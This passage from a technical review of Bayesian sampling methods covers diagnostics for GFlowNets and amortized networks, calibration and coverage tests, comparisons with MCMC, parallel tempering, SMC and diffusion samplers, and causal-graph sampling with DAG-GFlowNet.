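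da Silva and colleagues prove that the score is zero exactly when the sampler is correct, provided that every possible *S* of the chosen size has some chance of selection. In their experiments, each *S* contained up to 128 objects from a batch of trajectories, and they averaged over 32 batches. On problems small enough to compute the true distance, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and the test was up to a thousand times faster.

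They then used it on two published variants of the GFlowNet, *forward-looking* and *LED*, which spread information about the reward over the intermediate steps so that training gets feedback earlier. The variants sample correctly only if the program sets the flow of each finished object equal to its reward. Without this constraint, the loss can reach zero while the network samples in proportion to the reward times an arbitrary learned factor. The developer of LED confirmed by email that his code for one benchmark, generating sets, omitted the constraint, and said that his other experiments were correct.

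The unconstrained variants beat trajectory balance on the popular measures. They found more high-reward objects, and their best 100 objects had higher rewards. They also scored 100% on an accuracy measure that divides the samples' mean reward by the target's and caps the result at 1, whereas trajectory balance scored 94% on sets, 81% on bags (sets with repeats) and 97% on DNA sequences with laboratory-measured rewards. However, the flow-consistency test showed that trajectory balance was close to the target and the unconstrained variants were not. Counting modes and averaging top rewards had favoured samplers that were provably wrong, which is a reason for caution about any older comparison that uses only those measures.

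If the score stays poor no matter how long training lasts, the network may be unable to represent the right policy. For example, some graph networks cannot distinguish between certain edges that could be added next. When da Silva and colleagues trained such a network, its error never improved. They solved the problem by also giving the network the graph that each option would produce, but the computation per step then grows with the number of options.

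The paper also uses the measured score to calculate an upper limit on the true distance. One term in this limit is the sampler's largest error on the total probability of any *S*, multiplied by the number of objects and divided by twice the size of *S*. For the causal graphs on ten variables, with 128 objects in *S*, this multiplies the error by about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The guarantee is therefore of no practical use in problems of that size, and the evidence for the test is the measured correlations, which come from much smaller problems.

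### What a missed mode does to each check

The next table shows the results of the checks for three samplers on the two-hypothesis problem, where both rewards are 3, Z is 6 and log Z is 1.79. One sampler is correct, one never produces the second hypothesis, and one produces it in 10% of samples instead of 50%. The values are for an unlimited number of samples.

| Check | Correct | Never | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
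| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean reward (target: 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower bound on log Z | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Upper bound on log Z | 1.79 | infinite | 2.30 |
| Effective sample size | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Average weight | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Flow consistency, objects from the sampler | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Flow consistency, both hypotheses included | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

No check that uses only the sampler's own output can reveal a missed mode. Such checks include the effective sample size, the mean reward, the correlation on the sampler's own samples, and the flow-consistency test as usually run. The lower bound on log Z and the average weight do fall when a mode is missed, but nobody would notice without knowing log Z from another source. Henrique and Mesquita draw the test objects from a policy that takes occasional random steps, which helps only if those steps can reach the missing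 mode.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured how misleading effective sample size can be. A sampler that reproduced one of eight clusters in 16 dimensions had an effective sample size of 0.98 to nearly 1 while missing 87% of the target. *Normalizing flows*, another kind of neural sampler, covered two of the eight clusters after ordinary training with the reverse divergence, and their effective sample sizes were still between 0.91 and 0.97.

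Xu also proves that comparing the average weight with a reference value of Z has the opposite weakness (see the last column of the table). The comparison detects modes that the sampler never enters, but it cannot detect wrong proportions among the modes that the sampler does enter, however much computing power goes into the reference. In Xu's tests, the comparison showed nothing missing while up to 64% of the probability was in the wrong place. Effective sample size and average weight are therefore best used together. In any realistic sample, both would still miss a mode that the sampler reaches once in a million draws.

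Xu's own check searches for modes independently of the sampler. It climbs to a peak of the target from many random starting points, estimates the probability around each peak from its height and curvature, and compares this with the share of samples that fall nearby. On synthetic targets, the check took 2.7% of the computation used for training and estimated the missing probability to within 0.001. Finding a missed mode takes far less computation than fixing the sampler, because one point in the mode is enough to reveal it.

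The search can miss modes as well. In one test it found only four of the eight clusters. It found the same four with a quarter of the starting points, so it looked complete, but its estimate was wrong by 0.29. Xu proves that no finite number of reward evaluations can rule out a further mode, because another peak could always lie between the points examined.

Causal graphs and molecules have no curvature, but the search can still be applied to them. One can run a local search or several MCMC chains from scattered starting points, then add the hypotheses they find, along with any that experts already take seriously, to the sets for the flow-consistency test. This takes little compute compared with training, and it is the only version of the test that could have detected the collapsed sampler in the table.

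### Networks that answer for many data sets

The discussion so far has covered a single target distribution. A network that takes a data set as input and returns a posterior has a different target for every input, and it may do well on most data sets but badly on the one that matters.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate two causes of error for a given data set. Let *q* be the distribution that the network returns, and *q*\* the best distribution in the family it can choose from, such as the best Gaussian. With the evidence lower bound as the measure of quality,

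$$\log Z-\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\underbrace{\log Z-\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

Suppose log Z is 10.0 for some data set, the best member of the family reaches 9.4, and the network's answer reaches 8.9. Of the 1.1 shortfall, 0.6 comes from the family and 0.5 from amortization. A more flexible family could remove the first part, while reducing the second would take a larger network or longer training.

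One can estimate the amortization gap by taking the network's output for a data set and optimizing it further for that data set alone. The estimate is the resulting improvement in the lower bound, and it is too low if the optimizer gets stuck. When Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in image models, much of the error often came from the network rather than from the limited family of distributions.

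An approximation can be poor even when its amortization gap is small. If the posterior has two distant peaks of equal weight and the family contains only single-peaked distributions, the member with the best lower bound covers just one peak. A network that outputs exactly this member has no amortization gap but misses half of the posterior.

### Simulation-based calibration and coverage

If we can simulate data from the model, we can test such a network on problems with known answers. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) described the standard procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. For a numerical unknown, such as the strength of a causal effect, it works as follows:

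1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set using that value.
3. Give the data set to the network and draw, say, 99 values from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the true value. This is its rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat this for perhaps a thousand simulated data sets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posteriors are right, all 100 ranks are equally likely, because the true value and the 99 draws come from the same distribution. A histogram that is high at both ends means the true value falls outside the range of the draws too often, so the posteriors are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted to one side.

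*Expected coverage* expresses the same idea in terms of credible regions. For each simulated data set, one takes the smallest region to which the network gives 90% probability and checks whether it contains the true value, as it should in 90% of cases. One can check this without constructing the region, because the true value lies inside if fewer than 90% of the network's draws have a higher density than the true value. The same count gives the result for every other level, so one set of simulations produces the whole curve of actual against stated coverage.

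Suppose the correct posterior is always a Gaussian, and the network returns one with the right centre but half the width. Its 90% regions would contain the true value only 59% of the time. With a thousand simulations, the random error in this percentage is one or two points, so a fault of this size is easy to see.

Causal graphs have no natural order, but the method can use a number computed from the graph, such as how many arrows it has. Checking a single arrow is simpler. Among simulated data sets for which the network gives A → B a probability of about 70%, about 70% should come from graphs that contain the arrow.

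Unlike checks that rely on the sampler's output, these tests can catch a missed mode, because the true values come from the prior. A network that always returned "A → B" when twenty cells agree would be wrong in half of those simulations. The tests require a thousand posteriors, which takes seconds with a network that accepts any data set, but a GFlowNet trained for one data set would need a thousand training runs.

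A network can pass the tests while giving uninformative answers. If it ignored the four cells and always returned the prior (0.25, 0.25 and 0.5), it would be perfectly calibrated, since "no link" is true in half of all simulations. We therefore also need to measure how informative the answers are, for example by the average log-probability that the network gives to the truth.

Both tests also average over all the data sets the prior can generate, so overconfidence on some can offset excessive caution on others. *Posterior SBC* (2025) tests the method only near the real data. It draws true values from the posterior for those data, simulates additional data from each, and checks whether the method recovers the values from the real and simulated data combined.

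### Overconfidence and misspecified simulators

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) ran coverage tests on the main methods of the time in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*. The methods included networks that output the posterior, networks that learn the likelihood or a ratio of probabilities, and an older technique that keeps simulations resembling the data. All of them could produce overconfident posteriors on the benchmark problems. Training with the forward divergence favours posteriors that are too wide when the family of distributions is too limited, but a flexible network trained on a limited number of simulations can memorize them and become overconfident on new ones.

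Those tests used simulated data, and the problem can be worse with real data. In the protein example, the simulator treats the four cells as independent. If they were actually copies of one cell and always shared its state, the laboratory would have one observation instead of four, and the correct posterior probability of "no link" would be 36%. A network trained on the simulator would still give 8.7%. It would pass every calibration test, because the tests use the same simulator, and four identical cells would look like ordinary data.

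In this case the network correctly computes the posterior under a wrong model, and an exact calculation would have the same error. A different failure occurs when the real data are unlike anything in the simulations. The network then has to extrapolate, and its answer may be far from the posterior even under the assumed model. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that posteriors can become highly biased in this situation, and that running more simulations doesn't correct the bias.

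Their remedy is to train partly on real data, for which nobody knows the true values. Prior times likelihood, divided by the posterior probability, equals Z for every hypothesis. If the network's posterior is wrong, this ratio varies between hypotheses, so the loss penalizes the variance of its logarithm. VarGrad trains GFlowNets on the same principle. Training this way made the networks much more accurate on data outside the simulated range. The method cannot help the laboratory with the copied cells, since it only brings the network closer to the posterior under the assumed model.

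Others train the network to summarize simulated and real data in a way that makes the two look alike. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically and found that it worked well against noise missing from the simulator but could do harm when the prior was wrong. In that case, real data may differ from the simulations because the true values are unusual, and forcing the two to match erases the information that the network should report.

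### Repairs

If the likelihood is easy to compute, the simplest way to correct the sampler's errors is to weight each draw by prior times likelihood divided by the network's probability. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2023) did this for 42 black hole mergers. The median effective sample size was about 10% of the draws, which was plenty because drawing from a network takes so little computation. A very low effective sample size also helped identify events on which the network had failed. But weighting cannot restore a mode that produced no draws, and the effective sample size can be high even when such a mode exists.

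Refining the answer for one data set can close the amortization gap. In the example with log Z = 10.0, it could recover up to 0.5 of the missing 1.1, and the remaining 0.6 would require a better family. One can also start MCMC chains from the network's draws, which removes the limits of the family but does not make the chains any less likely to stay in the modes where they started. Either way, each answer takes longer, so refinement makes most sense for the few data sets whose weights look bad.

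An ensemble averages the posteriors of several networks. Suppose that, after twenty agreeing cells, one network puts all its probability on A → B and another puts all of its probability on B → A. Their average gives each theory a probability of one half, which is correct. Hermans and colleagues found that ensembles were generally more reliable than single networks. However, ensembles multiply the training time and cannot correct an error that all the members share.

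Conservative losses discourage overconfidence during training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of hypothesis and data from randomly shuffled pairs, and derives the posterior from its output. An ideal classifier's average outputs on true and shuffled pairs add up to 1. The loss penalizes departures from this sum, which discourages extreme answers without changing the ideal solution. The penalty reduced overconfidence most when simulations were scarce. The resulting posteriors tend to be wider than necessary, and they can still be overconfident for a particular data set, because the caution holds only on average over simulated data sets.

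None of these methods corrects a wrong simulator, because they all assume the prior and likelihood are right. Correcting one requires real cases with known answers. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of real measurements for which the true values were also measured to learn how real data differ from simulated data. The protein laboratory could do something similar by choosing experiments where the network predicted about a 68% probability that B would become active, giving the drug in each, and counting how often B did become active.

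## Choosing between a trained sampler, MCMC and diffusion

Training, checking and repairing a network takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to check first whether an older method such as MCMC would do. Running an MCMC chain for longer improves its estimates, but drawing more samples from a trained network doesn't reduce the systematic error from its approximation. Reducing that error requires reweighting the samples or training the network further.

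The choice also depends on whether the unknowns are continuous or discrete, and on whether the likelihood has a formula. For continuous unknowns, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) uses the gradient of log R(x) to propose long moves that the chain usually accepts. da Silva and colleagues point out that discrete objects such as graphs have no comparable all-purpose method, so researchers often have to invent moves for each problem. This strengthens the case for a trained sampler. If the likelihood has no formula, ordinary MCMC cannot compute the ratios it needs, and a GFlowNet has no exact reward. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which fits a model of how people make quick decisions, notes that a network trained on simulated data doesn't need the formula.

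When modes are far apart, a single MCMC chain that makes small moves is a weak baseline. A fair comparison should include parallel tempering or sequential Monte Carlo, which are much stronger.

### Parallel tempering

*Parallel tempering* runs several chains at once, each on a version of the target flattened to a different degree. Chain *i* samples in proportion to R(x) raised to the power βᵢ. The chain with β = 1 has the real target, and the chains with smaller values move more freely. From time to time, neighbouring chains propose to exchange their states. If chain *i* is at *x* and chain *j* is at *y*, they accept the exchange with probability

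$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{R(y)}{R(x)}\right)^{\beta_i-\beta_j}\right\}$$

This is the rule in *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026), written in terms of rewards. The rule does not change any chain's target distribution, so the method is still exact in the limit.

In the protein example with twenty agreeing cells, an ordinary chain accepted the step from A → B to "no link" about once in 64,000 attempts. A chain with β = 0.25 accepts it about once in 16, because 64,000 to the power 0.25 is about 16, so it crosses between the two linked theories every few dozen steps. When this chain is at B → A and the main chain is at A → B, the two rewards are equal. The chains therefore always accept an exchange, which moves the main chain to B → A without passing through "no link".

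Parallel tempering needs an extra chain for every temperature, and hard problems need many temperatures because neighbouring chains rarely exchange states if their targets differ too much. As in GFlowNet training, flattening the target also doesn't guide the search to a mode if the surrounding rewards contain no information about where it is.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) moves a population of samples, called particles, through a series of intermediate targets that end in the real one. With the notation for flows and policies, each round works as follows:

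1. Every particle moves from its state *s* to a new state *s*′, drawn from P_F.
2. The program multiplies the particle's weight by F(s′)P_B(s|s′) / (F(s)P_F(s′|s)).
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the program draws a new population in proportion to the weights, which duplicates heavy particles and drops light ones.

In the three-set example, suppose twelve particles start at the empty set and a fair coin flip determines each one's first element. On average, six land on {1} and six on {2}. With the correct flows of 2.5 and 3.5, their weights are in the ratio 5 to 7, so resampling leaves an average of five particles on {1} and seven on {2}, the proportions a perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce. SMC corrects the bad policy here, but this depends on the flows being correct.

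In practice the flows are unknown, so for continuous problems the common substitute is to move gradually from the starting distribution to the target, multiplying a falling power of the starting distribution by a rising power of the target. The distribution of the weighted particles approaches the target as their number grows, but with a limited number, resampling can eliminate a mode that looked unpromising early on.

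Without resampling, the product of the SMC weights is R(x)P_B/P_F. Trajectory balance trains the network to make this ratio equal Z, so SMC would have nothing to correct in a perfectly trained network.

| Method | What it needs | When it is exact | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC | Rewards, suitable moves | After unlimited steps | Stays in one mode |
| Parallel tempering | The same, at several temperatures | After unlimited steps | Takes many evaluations |
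| SMC | Rewards, intermediate targets | With unlimited particles | A few particles hold all the weight |
| GFlowNet | Rewards, construction steps, training | At zero loss on every trajectory | Misses modes |
| Network trained on simulations | A simulator, training | At the best possible average score | Unreliable on unfamiliar data |

### When training pays off

Suppose that training a network takes 1,000,000 reward evaluations, and that MCMC needs 500 evaluations for each independent sample. (Both numbers are only illustrative.) If drawing from the trained network takes no further evaluations, training pays off after 1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 samples. In general, the break-even number is

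$$N=\frac{\text{evaluations for training}}{\text{evaluations per MCMC sample}-\text{evaluations per network sample}}$$

Many analyses of a single data set don't need 2,000 independent samples. A hundred fair draws were enough to bring the protein laboratory's prediction to within about 0.02, and MCMC would produce them with 50,000 evaluations, a twentieth of the number used to train the network. Training compares better with MCMC if one network serves many data sets. With a hundred data sets, it would break even at 20 samples from each. A network for that many data sets would probably need more training, but even if it took four times as long, it would break even at only 80 samples each.

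The result depends heavily on how hard the target is for MCMC. If a chain takes only 20 evaluations per independent sample, training starts to save evaluations after 50,000 samples. At the other extreme, *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) ran parallel tempering at 16 temperatures and kept the coldest chain's position after every 64 HMC moves of 128 steps each. This comes to 131,072 evaluations per sample, so a million evaluations would produce fewer than eight samples. However, that was the number the experiment allowed, and parallel tempering might have worked with fewer.

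The calculation also assumes that both methods produce equally good samples. A mode that MCMC cannot reach is often also hard for the network to find during training, and another million evaluations may not help.

Measured break-even points vary as widely as the formula suggests. *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) trained a network to infer the properties of atmospheres from their spectra. Training took roughly as much computation as one run of *nested sampling*, another Monte Carlo method, so the network broke even after replacing about one such run. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) reports break-even points of five data sets or fewer against methods that keep only the simulations that resemble the data, and dozens of data sets when one neural method is compared with another.

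In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), a network trained for about 39 minutes to fit a simple model of graphs, then drew 500 posterior samples for each of 500 graphs in a total of 0.92 seconds. HMC took 33 minutes for the same 500 graphs, or about four seconds each, so the network would take less time overall, including training, after roughly 590 graphs. The network learned from simulated data, but the same calculation applies to a GFlowNet.

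Each time the network is replaced, the new one must be used enough times to make up for the computation spent training it. *Divide-and-Conquer* warns that a trained network is tied to details such as the number of parameters and the size of the data. Training a separate network for each experimental design cancels much of the computation saved by amortization.

### A greenhouse simulator

Archambault, Sahraoui and Syriani (2026), in *Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems*, faced this problem with a simulator of tomato growth. A *digital twin* is a computer model that its users keep matched to a real system, in this case six greenhouse compartments. The network had to propose simulator settings that reproduced the compartments' harvests. It adjusted five groups of parameters in turn, such as leaf geometry or sensitivity to temperature. Computing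 each reward required six simulations, one per compartment.

The smaller problem had only 2,625 combinations of settings. The network learned the main features of the target, including all four of its major modes when the adjustments were large. But training used 16,000 trajectories, about six for every combination, so simulating each combination once took less computation. Archambault and colleagues did this beforehand to have an exact answer for comparison.

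Allowing a second round of adjustments raised the number of combinations to 4.8 million. The table shows the results under an equal budget for retrieving settings. The tree-structured Parzen estimator is a standard optimizer that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Lower losses are better, and greater diversity means the best 20 settings differ more from each other.

| Adjustments | Method | Best loss | Median loss of the best 20 | Diversity | Training time |
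|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | GFlowNet | 0.539 | 0.561 | 6.81 | 12 h 52 min |
| Small | Parzen estimator | 0.542 | 0.560 | 5.19 | 1 h 38 min |
| Small | Random search | 0.547 | 0.709 | 7.41 | none |
| Large | GFlowNet | 0.535 | 0.611 | 7.61 | 8 h 42 min |
| Large | Parzen estimator | 0.595 | 0.670 | 6.39 | 1 h 46 min |
| Large | Random search | 0.570 | 0.671 | 7.66 | none |

The GFlowNet found good settings that were more varied than the optimizer's, but with small adjustments its quality barely improved and training took about eight times as long. Archambault and colleagues conclude that the computation required for amortization currently limits the method in the larger problem. The network is also specific to one set of observations, so it would need retraining for each new batch of harvest data.

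The study doesn't show that MCMC would have been better, because the two competitors were an optimizer and a random search, which can find good settings but don't sample them in proportion to a target. The reward was a decreasing function of the mismatch with the harvests, with a sharpness chosen by hand, rather than a true posterior.

### Diffusion samplers

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to reverse a process that adds noise to training data step by step until only noise remains. A *diffusion sampler* learns the same kind of reversal without any data, by evaluating only the reward R(x), or equivalently the *energy* E(x) = −log R(x).

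The sampler starts at a random point and takes a fixed number of steps, often 64 or 128. In each step, the network computes a shift from the current position, and the sampler adds that shift and Gaussian noise. A single step can only produce a distribution with one peak, but many steps can produce one with dozens.

A diffusion sampler is a continuous GFlowNet. Its state is the current point together with the step number, so no state can recur. The forward policy is the Gaussian for the next step, and the backward policy is the process that adds noise. The trajectory balance loss keeps its form, with densities in place of probabilities and Z multiplied by the density of the random starting point. Like other GFlowNets, diffusion samplers tend to collapse onto a few modes when they train only on their own samples.

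Many of them also take the gradient of log R(x) as an input at every step, which indicates where the reward rises. This helps training, but even a trained sampler then needs 128 gradient evaluations to draw one sample in 128 steps. In the illustrative calculation above, counting each gradient evaluation as a reward evaluation raises the break-even point from 2,000 samples to about 2,700.

### Posteriors under a pretrained diffusion model

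Diffusion models can also serve as priors. Suppose we have a blurred photograph and a diffusion model trained on sharp ones. The posterior for the sharp version is proportional to the model's probability p(x) times the likelihood r(x) of the blurred photograph given *x*. We can compute r(x), but not p(x), which is a sum over all the noisy paths that lead to *x*, so we can't use their product as an ordinary reward.

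*Relative trajectory balance*, which Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids computing p(x). It trains a second diffusion model, usually starting from a copy of the first, with the loss

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,P_F^{\text{post}}(\tau)}{r(x)\,P_F^{\text{prior}}(\tau)}\right)^2$$

The denominator in ordinary trajectory balance would be p(x)r(x)P_B(τ|x). If the pretrained model reverses the noising process correctly, p(x)P_B(τ|x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole trajectory, which is easy to calculate.

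Suppose the prior gives two images probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.9. Then Z is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. The new model should make every trajectory to the first image 0.1/0.26 = 0.38 times as likely as before, and every trajectory to the second 0.9/0.26 = 3.46 times as likely. The posterior probabilities are then 0.31 and 0.69. An image that the pretrained model cannot generate has posterior probability zero, however well it fits the photograph.

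### Counting energy evaluations

A comparison of a trained sampler with MCMC is fair only if it counts the energy evaluations used in training. On this measure, parallel tempering remains very hard to beat. According to *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025), even neural samplers that use MCMC or SMC to improve their training need considerably more energy evaluations than plain parallel tempering. *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo*, which proposes a rival method, calls parallel tempering the gold standard.

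That paper held parallel tempering to a fixed budget of about 537 million evaluations for 4,096 samples. It notes that parallel tempering took significantly longer to finish, even with 16 copies running in parallel at each temperature. Each move of a chain can start only after the previous one finishes, so a method can use fewer evaluations and still take longer. The number of evaluations matters more when the reward comes from a slow simulation, while running time matters more when the reward is a quick formula on a graphics processor.

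*On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* uses "searchers" to explore the target and pass what they find to a diffusion sampler, the "learner". On one high-dimensional benchmark, two rounds of searching took 12 million energy calls and training the learner took 8 million. Finding the modes used more of the budget than learning to reproduce them, which suggests that combining classical exploration with neural training works better than using either alone.

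### Combining the methods

A network can help a classical method directly. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025) trains networks to move samples between neighbouring temperatures, so that chains accept more exchanges. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* instead uses exchanges between temperatures to train a diffusion sampler. *Continuously Tempered Diffusion Samplers* (2025) also uses temperature, training the sampler on a continuous range of flattened targets so that it explores more widely.

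*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling*, first released in October 2025, combines a trained network with sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) so that each improves the other. The network's policy moves the particles, and its learned flows serve as the intermediate targets. SMC corrects the network's mistakes, and the corrected samples become training data for the policy. The method trains the policy with trajectory balance and the flows with subtrajectory balance, so that errors in the flows don't degrade the policy.

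The replay buffer also keeps each sample's importance weight, so the network trains on past samples in roughly the target's proportions. Early in training, a few samples would hold nearly all the weight. The program therefore raises the weights to a power below 1, chosen so that the effective sample size is at least 5% of the population.

The next table gives the *Sinkhorn distance* between samples and target, which is roughly how far the samples would have to move to match the target. SMC is a classical method without a network, and the middle column is a diffusion sampler trained on its own samples. The combined method's scores come from its network alone, without SMC at the end. The methods could use gradients only in the rows after the first four, and in those rows the SMC column shows the better available result.

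| Target | SMC | Trajectory balance | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Gaussian clusters, 2 dimensions | 41.2 | 607 | 6.5 |
| 40 Gaussian clusters, 5 dimensions | 1,788 | 3,110 | 83 |
| Funnel, 10 dimensions | 168 | 137 | 116 |
| Many wells, 32 dimensions | 29.1 | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| 40 Gaussian clusters, 50 dimensions | 24,241 | 3,904 | 3,579 |
| 10 heavy-tailed clusters, 50 dimensions | 1,477 | 2,129 | 2,018 |
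| Many wells, 64 dimensions | 75.8 | 66.0 | 68.6 |

The gains are largest where ordinary training collapses. In two dimensions, the weighted buffer alone brought the distance down to 6.5. In five dimensions, the buffer alone reached 2,814 and SMC alone 331, so the network needed both. In the five-dimensional case, the lower bound on log Z fell from −5.2 to −11.5 while the upper bound improved from 3,157 to 2.3. The true value is 0, so anyone looking only at the lower bound would have preferred the collapsed network.

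The results are less clear when gradients are available. Classical SMC did best on the heavy-tailed clusters. On the 64-dimensional wells, the combined method was slightly worse than plain trajectory balance by one measure but much better by another. These results compare final quality rather than computation. Training in the gradient-free tests ran for 20,000 epochs with a batch size of 2,000, or up to 40 million trajectories. Parallel tempering was not among the methods compared.

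The hardest continuous test was alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms whose possible shapes the sampler had to produce with the right frequencies. Plain trajectory balance failed with numerical errors. With the weighted buffer alone, the bounds on log Z were −4,504 and 311. Adding SMC narrowed them to −180 and −166, but a gap of 14 is still far from a perfect fit. The reference samples came from long parallel tempering simulations, so this older method had already solved the problem well enough to be the standard for comparison.

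The paper tested the buffer without SMC on discrete objects. On RNA sequences of 14 letters, the correlation between log-probability and log-reward rose from 0.785 to 0.827. On molecules built from six fragments, it rose from 0.629 to 0.863, but simply adding random steps during training gave 0.894. The paper leaves Bayesian posteriors over model parameters to future work, so the evidence for sampling hypotheses is still indirect.

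### Which method for which problem

For a single data set, HMC is the natural first choice when the unknowns are continuous and a gradient is available. If chains from different starting points give different results, parallel tempering is the next method to try. A diffusion sampler becomes attractive when very many samples are needed from the same target, or when the prior is a pretrained diffusion model.

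If thousands of data sets come from the same model, training one network is usually worthwhile. MCMC can then handle the cases where the network fails. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) uses diagnostics to decide which data sets can keep the network's fast answer and which need MCMC. It reports that this saved computation while keeping the posteriors accurate on problems with tens of thousands of data sets.

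For a single posterior over discrete objects, such as causal graphs, parallel tempering with well-designed moves is worth trying before training anything. If chains from scattered starting points agree, training a GFlowNet is unlikely to be worthwhile unless the user needs many thousands of draws. If the chains disagree, the hypotheses they found can still go into a GFlowNet's replay buffer.

When each reward takes minutes to simulate, the choice of method depends first on how many objects there are. Scoring every object gives the exact answer and is feasible for a few thousand, as in the smaller greenhouse problem. If there are millions, both MCMC and a GFlowNet may need a fast approximation to the simulator to be practical.

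## Sampling causal graphs from data

Causal graphs are a good test of this advice, because researchers have run GFlowNets, MCMC and variational methods on the same data. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, introduced DAG-GFlowNet, which takes a table of measurements and learns to draw causal graphs from their posterior. (DAG stands for *directed acyclic graph*.)

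### Building a graph arrow by arrow

Construction starts from a graph with all the variables and no arrows. At each step, the network outputs a probability of stopping and, if it continues, a probability for each arrow it could add. With 20 variables, there are 380 possible first arrows.

Before each choice, the program applies a *mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden arrow to zero. An arrow is forbidden if the graph already contains it or it would close a cycle. For example, if a graph on three variables contains A → B → C, the only arrow left to add is A → C. To find the forbidden arrows, the program keeps a table of which variables are upstream of which. When it adds an arrow from X to Y, it marks X and everything upstream of X as upstream of both Y and everything downstream of Y. Updating the table takes much less work than searching the whole graph for cycles.

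The mask guarantees that every sampled graph is acyclic. Some variational methods only penalize cycles, so they occasionally produce them. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) guarantees acyclicity in another way. It connects variables only through intermediate nodes called factors, orders the factors, and inserts each variable into that order. All arrows follow the order, so they cannot form a cycle.

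### The reward

The reward of a graph G is R(G) = P(D|G)P(G), where D is the data. The likelihood P(D|G) averages over all possible effect strengths, so the network only has to choose the arrows. (The next section covers samplers that also choose the strengths.) This average has a simple formula in two common cases. The *BDe score* is for discrete variables and allows any pattern of dependence on the direct causes. The *BGe score* is for continuous variables and assumes linear effects with Gaussian noise.

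The choice of prior P(G) matters because giving every graph the same prior puts almost all the probability on graphs with many arrows, as Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*. They mostly use a prior that shrinks by a factor of *n* for each arrow, where *n* is the number of variables. With 20 variables, adding an arrow then raises the reward only if it makes the data more than 20 times as likely.

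### Detailed balance when every graph can be final

Detailed balance usually requires the network to learn a flow for every state. DAG-GFlowNet doesn't need these flows, because construction can stop at any graph. The flow that leaves G through the stop action must equal the reward of G, so F(G) = R(G)/P_F(stop|G). Substituting this for both flows in the detailed balance condition gives, for a step from G to G′,

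$$R(G)\,P_F(G'\mid G)\,P_F(\text{stop}\mid G')=R(G')\,P_B(G\mid G')\,P_F(\text{stop}\mid G)$$

The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. With a uniform backward policy, P_B is 1/*k* for a graph G′ with *k* arrows, since any of them could have been the last one added. The program then only has to learn the forward policy. It trains on steps from a replay buffer and takes some random steps to explore.

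The loss needs only the ratio of two rewards, which is quick to compute. With the usual priors, log R(G) is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. If the new arrow runs from X to Y, only Y's term changes:

$$\log R(G')-\log R(G)=\text{score}(Y\mid\text{old causes and }X)-\text{score}(Y\mid\text{old causes})$$

In a graph with 50 variables, the program therefore rescores one variable instead of 50.

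This difference also explains why training gets harder with more data. In the two-protein example, adding an arrow multiplied the reward by about 5 with four agreeing cells and by about 64,000 with twenty. The network has to reproduce such jumps in its probabilities. Deleu and colleagues observed this problem and note that scaling the jumps down doesn't solve it, because that amounts to raising the reward to a power, which changes the posterior.

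### Markov equivalence

Suppose there are two variables. The graph with no arrow has a reward of 1, and each of the two graphs with one arrow has a reward of 4, so Z = 9. From the empty graph, the network should stop with probability 1/9 and add each arrow with probability 4/9. After adding one, it must stop, because the mask forbids the reverse arrow. The balance condition holds for both arrows, since 1 × 4/9 × 1 = 4 × 1 × 1/9.

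The posterior probability that an arrow exists is 8/9, and its two possible directions are equally likely. The graphs for the two directions have the same reward because they are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same conditional independencies. Observational data cannot distinguish such graphs, as *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) explains. The BGe score and the standard version of the BDe score give Markov equivalent graphs equal likelihoods.

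With three variables, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent. In all three, A and C are dependent, but knowing B makes them independent. In A → B ← C, A and C are independent until we know B, so we can use observational data to distinguish this graph from the other three. We can therefore learn some arrow directions from observation alone, while others require an intervention.

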